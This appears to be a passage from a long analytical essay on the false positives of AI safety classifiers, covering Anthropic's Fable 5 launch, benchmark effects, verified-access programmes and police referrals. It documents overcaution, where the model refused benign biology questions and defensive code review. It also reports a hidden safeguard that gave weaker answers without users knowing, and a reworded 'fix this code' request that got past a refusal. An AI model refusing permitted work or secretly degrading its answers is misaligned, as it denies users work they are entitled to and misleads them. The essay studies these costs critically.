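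A dispute put Anthropic under pressure over the margin soon after the company released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Amazon researchers found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

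Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this increase but didn't quantify it. The 99% figure covers only one known technique, so it doesn't measure how many attacks of other kinds the classifier would catch.

Anthropic said the blocked technique was not very dangerous. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If helping attackers were the only harm that counted, the new classifier would be hard to justify, since it added false flags to block something freely available elsewhere. But the controls had kept honest users from Fable 5 for nearly three weeks, and a few more false flags were probably less harmful than a longer suspension. That is a reason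 to satisfy a regulator, but it doesn't show that the blocked requests were harmful.

### Moving a threshold and improving a classifier

A provider can reduce false flags by raising the threshold or by improving the classifier, but raising the threshold also means missing more attacks. In the table of scores, raising it from 4 to 7 cuts false flags from 431,000 to 31,000 a day and attacks caught from 90 to 70. A better classifier might produce only 31,000 false flags and still catch 90 attacks.

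Jawad and colleagues report both kinds of change. Permitting more misses raised the share of benign documents that passed from 58% to 86%. When they instead kept the permitted miss rate at 10% and replaced the judge, GPT-4o mini, with the newer GPT-5.4 mini, the share rose from 58% to 78%. The newer judge missed 1% of the attacks in the test and the older one missed 2%, so the gain did not come from letting more attacks through.

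Anthropic reports an improvement of this second kind for a later model. According to Pogorelec (2026), *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

A higher threshold or a narrower definition of what to block, as in Anthropic's August 2026 biology update, could also have reduced the number of blocks. The claim of equal robustness rules out a higher threshold. Outsiders could check that claim if they had both versions' detection rates on the same set of attacks.

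The July classifier is harder to categorize. Anthropic trained it to recognize one technique better, and it did. But to a programmer whose ordinary debugging was now blocked, the new classifier would have looked the same as a lower threshold.

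## Checking a flag before acting on it

Before blocking, suspending or reporting a flagged user, a provider can run a second classifier, have a person read the conversation, ask the user what the work is for, or find out who the user is. Each check adds new evidence, which multiplies the odds of misuse by its own likelihood ratio. The provider has to measure that ratio on conversations the detector has already flagged, because it will use the check only on those.

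### A second classifier

Suppose two classifiers each catch 95% of misuse and wrongly flag 1% of benign conversations, and the provider acts only when both flag a conversation. If their errors are independent, the pair catches 95% × 95%, or about 90%, of misuse and wrongly flags 1% × 1%, or 0.01%, of benign conversations.

In practice, two classifiers often make mistakes on the same conversations. If the second repeats 20% of the first one's false positives, the combined false-positive rate is 1% × 20%, or 0.2%, which is twenty times the 0.01% expected if their mistakes were independent. The table gives the daily results for the imaginary provider with ten million conversations, 100 of them harmful.

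| | Harmful conversations flagged | Benign conversations flagged | Odds of misuse after the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier alone | 95 | about 100,000 | 1 to 1,050 |
| Both, independent errors | 90 | about 1,000 | 1 to 11 |
| Both, a fifth of mistakes repeated | 90 | about 20,000 | 1 to 220 |

The second flag has a likelihood ratio of 95 (95% divided by 1%) if the two classifiers' errors are independent, but only 4.75 (95% divided by 20%) if the second classifier repeats a fifth of the first one's mistakes. Testing the second classifier on ordinary chats would give a false-positive rate of 1% in both cases. To measure how often it repeats the first one's mistakes, a developer can run it on 1,000 chats that the first classifier wrongly flagged. If it flags 200 of them, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, so this test needs far fewer conversations than a test of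 the whole system.

The figure of a fifth is an average that may combine two very different groups. Of the 100,000 false flags, perhaps 80,000 are accidents, such as a novelist's odd phrase, and 20,000 come from toxicologists and penetration testers doing their jobs. A second classifier might clear all of the accidents and none of the specialists. Nearly everyone still flagged would then be a specialist, and a third classifier of the same kind would clear almost none of them.

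Shared errors are less of a problem for catching attacks. If both classifiers tend to detect the same attacks, the second will confirm more than 95% of the attacks the first one flags, and the pair will catch more than 90% of misuse. The pair can never catch more than the first classifier does alone, so the first needs a low threshold.

The second classifier is most useful if it has evidence that the first one lacked, such as the model's answer, the earlier part of the conversation or the user's previous sessions. A larger classifier trained on the same examples may just make the same mistakes with higher confidence scores.

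### Refusal rates on real traffic

Anthropic's anti-jailbreak classifiers are among the few with published results on real traffic. The company trains them on examples produced from a "constitution", a set of rules describing allowed and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations. That is about 19 more refused conversations, so the true increase could easily be a third lower or 50% higher.

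*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the successor, which works in two stages. A probe checks the model's activations on all traffic and escalates anything suspicious to a classifier that uses more compute. Anthropic ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 in a shadow deployment, recording its decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05% of queries. The second stage therefore cleared about 109 of every 110 queries it received. Because the second stage processed so little of the traffic, the system increased compute by only 3.5%.

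These results show that a first stage can flag queries readily without affecting many users. If the probe had blocked everything it escalated, it would have refused more than one query in twenty. Red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it, also found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that gets the model to answer all eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The red-teaming result doesn't measure how well the system catches a project split over several sessions.

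The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% can't be read as a nearly eightfold improvement, because the first figure is an increase per conversation and the second is a rate per query. In a conversation with ten queries, a rate of 0.05% per query gives about a 0.5% chance of at least one refusal if the errors are independent. Errors probably cluster, which would make the real chance lower.

For the imaginary provider, a 0.05% refusal rate would mean 5,000 refusals a day if each conversation had one query. Even if these included all 100 harmful conversations, only 2% of the refusals would be correct. That may be accurate enough for refusing a query, but a refusal is poor evidence for banning someone.

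*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) confirms that Google has also put probes into production versions of Gemini. The paper concentrates on cyberattacks and finds that probes trained on short texts perform poorly on long ones. It recommends using a probe to classify the clear cases and a language model with written instructions to classify the uncertain ones. The language model needs much more compute but may detect a mention of a client's contract that the probe missed.

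### Human review and appeals

At ten minutes a flag, the provider in the example would need 23 full-time human reviewers if the two classifiers' errors were independent, and about 420 if the second repeated a fifth of the first one's mistakes. Each reviewer would see about four real attacks a day in the first case and about one a week in the second. In the second case, a reviewer who cleared every flag without reading it would be right 99.6% of the time.

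A provider can test whether its reviewers are still paying attention by adding known attacks to their queue. It can also hide the classifiers' results from reviewers for a sample of cases. Reviewers who know that two classifiers have flagged a conversation as dangerous may simply agree, in which case their review adds little evidence beyond those results.

Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the attacks and 10% of the benign conversations they see. If the classifiers are independent, reviewers would confirm about 81 attacks and 100 benign conversations a day, so 45% of their decisions against users would be correct. If the classifiers make the same mistakes, reviewers would confirm 81 attacks and 2,000 benign conversations, and only 4% of those decisions would be correct. Review therefore does not make up for a poor pair of classifiers, and it also misses nine attacks a day that the classifiers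 flagged.

Those error rates are also optimistic for specialist work. A reviewer without training in biology can't tell a routine toxicology protocol from an alarming one, and even experts disagreed about the five biology cases in Anthropic's report. Ten minutes is also too short to gather the outside evidence that Gregory Koblentz wanted for those cases. A sensible provider would send biology flags to a few biologists and give them much more time for each one, which is only possible if earlier stages have removed most of the false positives.

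Review also reduces users' privacy, because a person can only read conversations that the provider has kept. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page says the company keeps Mythos data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. Anthropic is developing an alternative in which automated monitoring runs on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. This would give a hospital or a law firm more control over its conversations, but human reviewers might have less information when investigating a flag.

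Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows the company to warn users it suspects of a violation, slow or limit their access, suspend them or terminate their accounts. A reviewer who is still unsure after checking a flag can therefore choose a warning.

Appeals catch some of the remaining mistakes and help the provider learn what its detectors get wrong. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026. If a provider records its reasons for reversing bans, developers can train the next detector on the cases that turned out to be benign, which are much better examples than invented chats about harmless topics such as cooking.

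The few banned users who appeal are a biased sample. Some are presumably attackers who risk nothing by appealing, while a wrongly banned student who can open another account may not bother. A rejected appeal doesn't prove misuse either, especially if the same team handled both decisions. The provider can correct for some of the sampling bias by also reviewing a random sample of bans that nobody appealed.

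People also need to know they have been flagged before they can complain. OpenAI invites approved security users to report blocks of clearly defensive requests by sending the exact message, the model, the time and a short description of the task with sensitive details removed. These details link the mistake to a particular request. Someone whose conversation only raised a hidden suspicion score would not know there was anything to report.

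### When to tell the police

In June 2025, OpenAI banned an account after its systems flagged conversations about violence. The company says it considered telling the Canadian police but concluded that the case did not meet its standard for a referral, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. In February 2026, the account's owner carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI contacted the police afterwards and later loosened its criteria for referrals.

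The shooting alone isn't enough to decide where the threshold for reporting should be, even though a report looks obviously right in hindsight. We would also need to know how many other accounts looked equally worrying and led to nothing. Suppose a provider bans 10,000 accounts a year over violent content, and 10 of their owners go on to attack someone. If it reported every banned account to the police, 0.1% of the reports would concern a future attacker. If reviewers could pick out the 500 most worrying accounts, and these included 5 of the 10 attackers, the share would be 1%.

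The main argument for reporting at such a low probability is that the police can learn things the provider can't, such as whether there was earlier violence at the same address or a recent attempt to buy a gun. If such a record were 50 times as common among attackers as among the other people reported, finding one would raise the probability from 1% to about 34%. Requiring a threat to be imminent can also exclude people who plan for months and never mention a date. And once a provider has banned an account, it can't wait for a clearer sign, because it will see no more evidence from that account.

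The main argument against reporting flagged users to the police is the harm to the other 99% of them. Some are novelists, and many are probably angry, frightened or ill. Armed officers at the door can endanger a person in distress, and people who fear being reported may stop telling anyone about violent thoughts. Thousands of weak reports could also make the few strong ones harder to find. In countries where the police persecute dissidents, a report could do more harm than the violence it was meant to prevent.

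Much of this disagreement depends on what the police would do with a report. The earlier table of responses assumed that a report does a million units of harm to an innocent person and prevents a million units if the user is an attacker, which put the threshold at 50%. If a specialist unit only checked its records and closed most cases without contacting anyone, the harm to an innocent person might be 10,000 units, and the threshold would fall to about 1%. The group of 500 accounts would then just meet the threshold for reporting, but the full group of 10,000 would not. A lower threshold is therefore reasonable if the police have agreed to check quietly first, but hard to defend if they send a patrol car in response to every report.

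### Asking users for their purpose

Asking what a request is for takes little effort, and honest users often have a good answer. The answer is evidence only if honest users and misusers tend to answer differently. Suppose 80% of honest specialists give a plausible professional reason when a chatbot asks. The table shows how that reason becomes weaker evidence of honest use as more misusers learn to give one.

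| Misusers who give a plausible reason | Effect of a reason on the odds of misuse | Effect of no reason |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Divides them by 8 | Multiplies them by 4.5 |
| 40% | Divides them by 2 | Multiplies them by 3 |
| 80% | None | None |
| 95% | Multiplies them by about 1.2 | Divides them by 4 |

At first, a stated reason is fairly good evidence of innocence. If the provider loosens safeguards for users who give one, attackers will notice, and they can copy it by adding one sentence. A reason then no longer changes the odds of misuse. If attackers become more careful about giving a reason than honest users are, it becomes a slight sign of misuse. Something like this may explain why the student defenders in Campbell and colleagues' data were refused more often when they said they had permission.

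A provider that measured last year how well stated purposes distinguish benign users from attackers could be badly wrong today. Follow-up questions help only for a while, because an attacker can ask another chatbot how a toxicologist would answer them.

Asking users about their purpose can still be worthwhile when the answer shows that they don't need the most dangerous details. If a user explains that the poisoning is for a scene in a novel, the reply can describe the symptoms, the panic and the coroner's doubts without giving a dose. The provider is no surer that the user is a novelist, but the reply is less useful to a poisoner. Asking doesn't help a toxicologist who needs the dose.

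### How much a verified identity is worth

Verified access replaces the user's claim with evidence that is harder to fake. The provider checks who someone is and what they do, and loosens the safeguards for those who pass. If 95% of legitimate specialists and 5% of misusers pass, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 5% / 95%, so it divides the odds of misuse by 19. If a user's odds of misuse were 1 to 11 after two independent flags, passing would lower them to about 1 to 210.

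The threshold should be higher for verified users. In the table of suspicion scores from 1 to 10, a provider that considered a miss 10,000 times as bad as a false flag needed a likelihood ratio of at least 10, so it set its threshold at 7. For a verified user from the same population, it needs a ratio of at least 190. Conversations scoring 7 or 8 have a ratio of only 100, so the threshold rises to 9, which eliminates most of the false flags.

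However, a misuser who passes the check may get more dangerous help than before. If that made a miss ten times as bad, the ratio needed would fall from 190 to 19, and the threshold would go back to 7. A provider that wants to unlock more dangerous capabilities therefore needs a check that fewer misusers can pass.

Misusers' 5% chance of passing is also hard to keep low. If rejected misusers could keep reapplying, with an independent 5% chance each time, about 40% would pass within ten attempts, and a pass would then divide the odds of misuse by only about 2.5. A provider should keep a record of previous applications and treat repeated failures as evidence of misuse.

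### Verified access for security work

Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes of this kind for cybersecurity. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* announced three tiers of access for defenders whose work the company's general models block. OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. The table combines the rules from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page and from OpenAI.

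| Tier | Work it is meant for | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Organizations |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight systems | Organizations |
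| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Organizations and individuals |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced authorized security assessments, vulnerability research | Organizations |

Anthropic asks for stronger evidence at each higher tier. An individual who applies for Defense Access needs a physical government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm that applies for Red Team Access must show evidence such as a recognized accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly listed vulnerability. Without such evidence, it needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and proof of recent work. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government. It aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team decisions.

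Users with a pass still face some safeguards. Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious aim at every tier, and it warns that approved users may still have some requests blocked by mistake. At OpenAI, approved users have to turn on the looser safeguards, which are off by default. Access to them also depends on the model. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organization has Daybreak Red.

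Both companies also try to make sure the person using an account is the one they verified. Anthropic requires Defense Access organizations to replace API keys, the codes that let software use a model, at least every seven days, and will stop accepting long-lived keys on December 15, 2026. Anthropic had found that criminals were using a stolen key for about three weeks. OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan and a physical security key. Applicants also go through a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

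The checks can also fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual Blue accounts it affected. It apologized and asked the users to apply again, but did not promise to restore their access. Any honest researchers among them would have lost access because of OpenAI's error. A genuine credential doesn't guarantee honesty, either. One extortionist in Anthropic's September 2026 case studies claimed to have collected legitimate rewards for reporting bugs from two of the companies they had attacked.

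Knowing who someone is doesn't show that they have permission to run a test, so Anthropic also asks in-house teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It still relies on the applicant's word for this. Work for clients also needs a separate approval, and under the version for services, the client may receive only finished results that the firm's staff have reviewed. So the penetration tester with a client's contract would need a qualifying firm, approval for Red Team Access and a second approval for client work before doing the job with fewer blocks.

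### Biology and the limits of classifiers

Verification matters even more in biology because, Anthropic argues, harmful and beneficial work can be almost the same. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. People who want to cause harm know this and can present a dangerous task as ordinary research.

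Anthropic's August 2026 update to Fable 5 shows that a better classifier can help some benign users but not all of them. The company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe benign uses in more detail and retrained it. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85%. The change mainly helped clinicians and people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic said professional biologists would have to wait for trusted access.

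The argument behind this holds when a vaccine researcher and a weapon-maker ask identical questions, as the student and the thief did. But some of the benign requests Anthropic currently blocks may still be distinguishable from harmful ones. Biology blocks fell by about another 40% between Fable 5.1 and 5.2, reportedly without weakening protection, so part of the apparent limit came from a classifier that could still be improved.

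The company's Life Sciences Verification Program now gives life sciences professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. OpenAI's counterpart requires a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply for the organization, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. An earlier version of OpenAI's program was open only to selected institutions with service agreements, and OpenAI acknowledged that its standard safeguards could cause high friction for some researchers with beneficial aims.

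These checks should work well against an impostor with no laboratory. They are much weaker against a state programme, whose scientists have genuine names, publications and an institute. The chikungunya applicants planned to work at a military research institute, where their project might have fitted the mission. If scientists in a state programme pass as often as other scientists do, passing doesn't change the odds that an applicant intends misuse, and the provider must judge the institution as well as the person. Doing so will probably exclude some honest scientists because of where they work.

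### Who is left out

The programmes suit people with employers. An independent security researcher can get Defense Access or Daybreak Blue, but not the tier for penetration testing at either company. An independent biologist has no affiliation for OpenAI to verify. Anthropic's cyber programme excludes users on its free plan, and OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18, which rules out younger teenagers learning to defend networks. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and a scientist in a country that a provider doesn't serve can't get access by supplying better documents. OpenAI's support staff also can't override a failed verification.

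No programme verifies novelists. If one required a publishing contract, it would exclude people writing a first book who don't yet have a contract. A programme that verified students by checking their enrolment would admit a thief who had enrolled.

Verification can also make honest users who remain unverified look more suspicious. Suppose that 10,000 honest users and one misuser ask the same kind of question. If 80% of the honest users apply for verification and 95% of those pass, 7,600 of them move to the verified group. The misuser has a 5% chance of joining them. Among the users who remain, the odds of misuse rise from 1 to 10,000 to about 1 to 2,500, so an unverified student or novelist who asks the same question as before looks about four times as suspicious.

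Under the cost rule, the provider should then flag unverified users on weaker evidence. It may also feel freer to flag them, because the professionals who would complain most effectively have already left the group. If it counts only complaints, it will underestimate the harm to the users who remain. A provider could limit this by tracking false positives separately for unverified users, and by accepting confirmation from a school or professional society when a user has none from an employer.

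## What false flags have cost legitimate users

The effects of broad blocking on honest users are unusually well documented for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic launched the model on June 9, 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which is training another model on a model's answers to copy its abilities. Flagged requests went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic deliberately set the system to send most biology and chemistry requests there. It later said that almost all biology queries were blocked at launch. Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

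That figure includes correct blocks, as The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions that false flags disrupted. It is also a poor guide to the effect on any particular profession. If 3% of sessions concerned biology and all of them fell back, the average could stay under 5% while biologists lost the model entirely.

### Complaints from the first weeks

Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of essentially every session in Claude Code. One of those sessions contained only the word "hello!". *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) collected this and other complaints the day after the launch. One user couldn't get help editing the résumé of an application security architect. The immunologist Derya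 Unutmaz wrote that the model treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk.

Famulare's case is the strangest because the message contained nothing to flag. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including stored memory and files. Famulare said no files or tool results were present, but stored notes about disease modelling might have been. That is a guess, and a simple fault in the classifier would explain Famulare's report equally well.

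The biology classifier flagged requests from developers who weren't doing biology. Osmani's *Notes on Anthropic's Fable 5* lists a statistics calculator for clinical trial data, a variable named DNA, a request for help with nicotine withdrawal, and a question about the model's favourite lobe-finned fish. Osmani also says that anything containing the letters "bio" set off the filter, but the example given, "dependency", doesn't contain them. Users can reliably report that a request was downgraded, but they are much less able to say why.

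Reece (2026) quotes another developer, Salvatore Sanfilippo, who said that the filters often blocked even medical questions. Silicon Canals reports that questions about mRNA vaccines, prions and basic cancer mechanisms were also blocked.

Security researchers complained that Fable 5 wouldn't do ordinary defensive work. Willison (2026) quotes Kate Moussouris on the tests that led to the June export controls. When the testers asked the model to review code with known or planted vulnerabilities for security issues, it refused. It complied when they asked it to "fix this code", and they turned the output, by hand and in several steps, into scripts that test the patches. So the model refused the request a defender would naturally make but accepted a vaguer one. *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, a French report on the same dispute, describes researchers'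 complaints that simple code analysis set off keyword filters.

None of these complaints shows how often false flags happen. People post about refusals and not about the normal answers they got, and the system was changing as they wrote. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes asking "What is protein?" the day after launch and getting a downgrade, though the same question soon got a normal answer. But Anthropic didn't dispute the general complaint. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined the company, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", as Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

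Goldman's article is mainly about a fourth safeguard, which users could not see. When Fable 5 detected work on building frontier language models, it was to give weaker answers. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations sent an average amount of traffic, roughly 30% of their requests would be affected. They probably send more, so the true share would be lower, but here too a tiny overall rate could greatly affect a few people.

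After an outcry, Anthropic apologized and said it would make the safeguard visible. Willison (2026) welcomed the change in a June 11 post but wanted the company to drop the whole category of refusals. If Anthropic's system card had not disclosed the safeguard, the affected users would have had no way to complain, because they would have thought the model was bad at the task.

### From single requests to whole conversations

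Most of these were classifiers of single requests and responses. They could read the surrounding conversation but did not check for a harmful project split up over several weeks, so their error rates can't substitute for those of a conversation-level detector.

Many of the blocks also resulted from Anthropic's decision to block a subject, rather than from detector errors in the usual sense. The classifier correctly identified "What is a cell?" as part of that subject, even though the user was innocent. When a conversation-level detector flags an innocent user, it has made an error even if it identified the topic correctly, because its purpose is to find misuse that the topic of a message doesn't reveal.

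A flag can affect a user beyond the message that caused it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that after safeguards switch a conversation to an Opus model, it stays there until the user switches back. The same safeguards may then flag the conversation again if the original request is still in it. Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message, which often helps. But if a monitor flags a student for the order of twenty questions, there is no single message to edit.

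The same page warns that text the user never typed can trigger a block, because the checks also cover web search results, connected services and files. This is a serious problem for a detector that adds up suspicion over months. If a novelist's research assistant fetched a page about poisons, the monitor would have to determine whether the novelist had asked for it.

A Fable 5 user who was wrongly flagged usually got an answer from a slightly weaker model. But if a provider treats a flag on a conversation as evidence about the person, it may then review or suspend the user, and the Fable 5 record contains very little about how honest users fare after that.

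### 120 exam questions

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small outside test, reports false-positive rates. It used the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice exam questions. Each question went to the model separately through Claude Code, with an instruction to reply with only a letter.

| Subject | Blocked by Fable 5 (of 15) | Blocked by Opus 4.8 (of 15) |
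|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 | 0 |
| Virology | 11 | 0 |
| College chemistry | 9 | 0 |
| College medicine | 8 | 0 |
| Computer security | 0 | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how long muscles take to restore their energy supply after hard exercise. Since Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions in the same setup, the blocks came from Fable 5's safeguards, not the questions' wording or the software used to send them.

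The headline rate of 36% depends almost entirely on the choice of subjects. All 43 blocks fell on the 60 questions in biology, chemistry, medicine and virology, so the rate was 72% in those subjects and zero in the others. Someone who asked one such question in twenty would have had about 3.6% of their questions blocked. That is in the same range as Anthropic's figure, so the two sources don't contradict each other, although Anthropic's figure counts sessions rather than questions.

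The write-up of the test also emphasizes that the classifier blocked high-school biology questions more often than virology questions. I would expect a broad topic filter to do something like this, but 15 questions per subject are too few to establish the pattern.

If the two true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about one time in ten. Even 15 out of 15 is compatible with a true rate of about 80%.

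Most of the other limits are stated in the test itself. It measured one configuration at one time, and Anthropic can retune the classifier without changing the model. The first 15 questions in a file are not a random sample, and exam questions are not typical of what people type. The test also did not cover long conversations. The zero for computer security is still informative, because exam questions on that subject are full of words about attacks. It suggests that the cybersecurity classifier reacted more to work on actual code than to vocabulary, which fits Moussouris's account better than the complaint about keywords.

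### Benchmark scores with the safeguards on

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how companies whose business is testing AI models dealt with the same classifiers. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged question went to Opus 4.8 automatically. Through the API, the interface that software developers use, a flagged question got a refusal unless the developer switched on this fallback. Testers could therefore score Fable 5 with Opus's help or count each refusal as a failure.

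Vals AI published scores with and without the fallback. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy was 93.18% with the fallback and 55.56% without it, a drop from second place to 94th. On the company's overall index, which covers economically useful tasks, the score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

The drop on GPQA Diamond was a real loss for a developer who hadn't configured the fallback, because more than a third of the questions went from a correct answer to none. It greatly overstates the loss to a student using the app. The student got correct answers to 93% of the questions, so even a perfect model could have added only about seven points.

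The loss is clearer on longer tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of extended work by AI agents, Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on those where Opus 4.8 did some or all of the work. The tasks involving Opus 4.8 may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the five-point difference doesn't show exactly how much the safeguards lowered performance. The overall pass rate of 22.0% is also slightly higher than these figures imply, since weighting the two rates by a 35% refusal share would give about 21%.

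A better comparison became possible in September, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. In Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable scores 55.8% on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Mythos scores 60.9%. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) attributes this 5.1-point gap to cybersecurity safeguards interfering with unrelated tasks. The safeguards probably did lower Fable's score, but the size of the effect is less certain. Anthropic gives a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model for a related science benchmark, and similar noise here could produce much of the gap.

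### The August update and later versions

On August 6, Anthropic began replacing the biology classifier. It had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution with advice from internal and external experts, then retrained the classifier on new data based on the revised rules. In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier reduced biology fallbacks across the company's products by 85%.

Anthropic released the new classifier first on its own apps and developer platform. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait, so for a time the same question could be treated differently depending on where the user had bought access. By then, flagged biology requests went to the newer Opus 5. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that users had seen sessions stop mid-task while the company was tuning the system.

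If the mix of requests in the tests stayed the same, about 85 of every 100 earlier biology fallbacks were for requests that Anthropic was willing to answer two months later. This is probably the best available estimate of how imprecise the launch classifier was. It still understates the harm to honest users, because the remaining 15 include requests from virologists, toxicologists and drug designers doing their jobs. Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

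However, Anthropic has described the 85% in two ways. In August, it said that all biology-related fallbacks had fallen by 85%. In September, it said that the safeguards fired 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. These could be different quantities, and any calculation using the figure depends on which one Anthropic measured.

Anthropic gave no matching figure for missed misuse, and none seems to have appeared since. It said it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but that doesn't show how much more the classifier missed than the old one. For Fable 5.1, the company reported outside testing of its cybersecurity safeguards and no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Those results are reassuring about determined attempts to break the system, but they don't include a miss rate or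 cover biology.

With Fable 5.1, cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session also fell by about 60%. In one part of the announcement, Anthropic describes this as 60% fewer false positives, but some of the drop came from a policy change that let the model look for software vulnerabilities. The baseline was also high, because Anthropic had tightened Fable 5's safeguards in July. Penetration testing and writing exploits still led to a fallback.

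Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. Pogorelec reports that biology blocks fell a further 40%, which would leave about 9 of the original 100 biology fallbacks if the successive percentages refer to comparable traffic. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) still directs organizations in biomedical research and cybersecurity to apply for Mythos.

It is hard to say how OpenAI and Google compare with Anthropic. Understanding AI judged Fable 5's filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. Anthropic's tests in June also suggest they are stricter for security work, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could identify the vulnerabilities at the centre of the export-control dispute. But GPT-5.5 refused more than half of the harmless human-protein requests in Weidener and colleagues' test. Nothing comparable to the Fable 5 record seems to be public for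 Google, whose published work on Gemini's probes focuses on how to build them. Fewer public complaints could mean fewer false flags, looser rules or blocks that users don't notice.

### An inventory of the costs

The evidence for the different costs is very uneven.

| Cost to honest users | Best evidence | What is measured |
|---|---|---|
| Lost time | Reports of sessions that stopped mid-task | Nothing |
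| Weaker answers | Benchmarks run with and without safeguards | Loss on test tasks |
| Charges for blocked requests | Anthropic's billing rules | The rule, but not the total charged |
| Suspended accounts | 42,000 bans reversed in the first half of 2026 | The number, but not the causes |
| Defensive work not done | Refusals of code review and system hardening | Refusals, but not their consequences |
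| Moves to less guarded models | A platform that rerouted refused requests | Single cases |
| Self-censorship | Studies of reading and searching under surveillance | Effects in other settings |

Lost time is probably the most common harm to legitimate users and the least studied. A false flag that wastes five minutes is trivial to one person, but a million of them waste about 83,000 hours. When several agents work together, a single blocked request can halt the whole job, according to the paper on the 120-question test.

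The best-measured harm to falsely flagged users is weaker answers, though the loss looks modest on most tasks. Users moved to the fallback model, Opus, may also get a model that is easier to attack. paddo reports that in Anthropic's own attack tests on Fable 5.1, every successful break occurred on the fallback model.

Under its published rule as of September, Anthropic charged for requests on Fable 5 and 5.1 that its biology, distillation or model-development classifiers stopped before any output. The charge was meant to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive. Anthropic didn't charge for cybersecurity requests stopped at that stage. If a classifier stopped an answer partway through, the user paid for the input and the part already written. A replacement answer from Opus cost extra, with a credit for some of the repeated processing.

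At $10 per million input tokens, a toxicologist who sent 200,000 tokens of research papers would pay $2 for a blocked request, or about five cents if the system had already processed and stored the papers. These sums are small, though an agent that retries automatically could multiply them. Anthropic justifies charging for blocked requests in these categories by saying that they have its lowest false-positive rates. But it blocks toxicology on purpose, so it may not count the request as a false positive even though the toxicologist paying for it is innocent.

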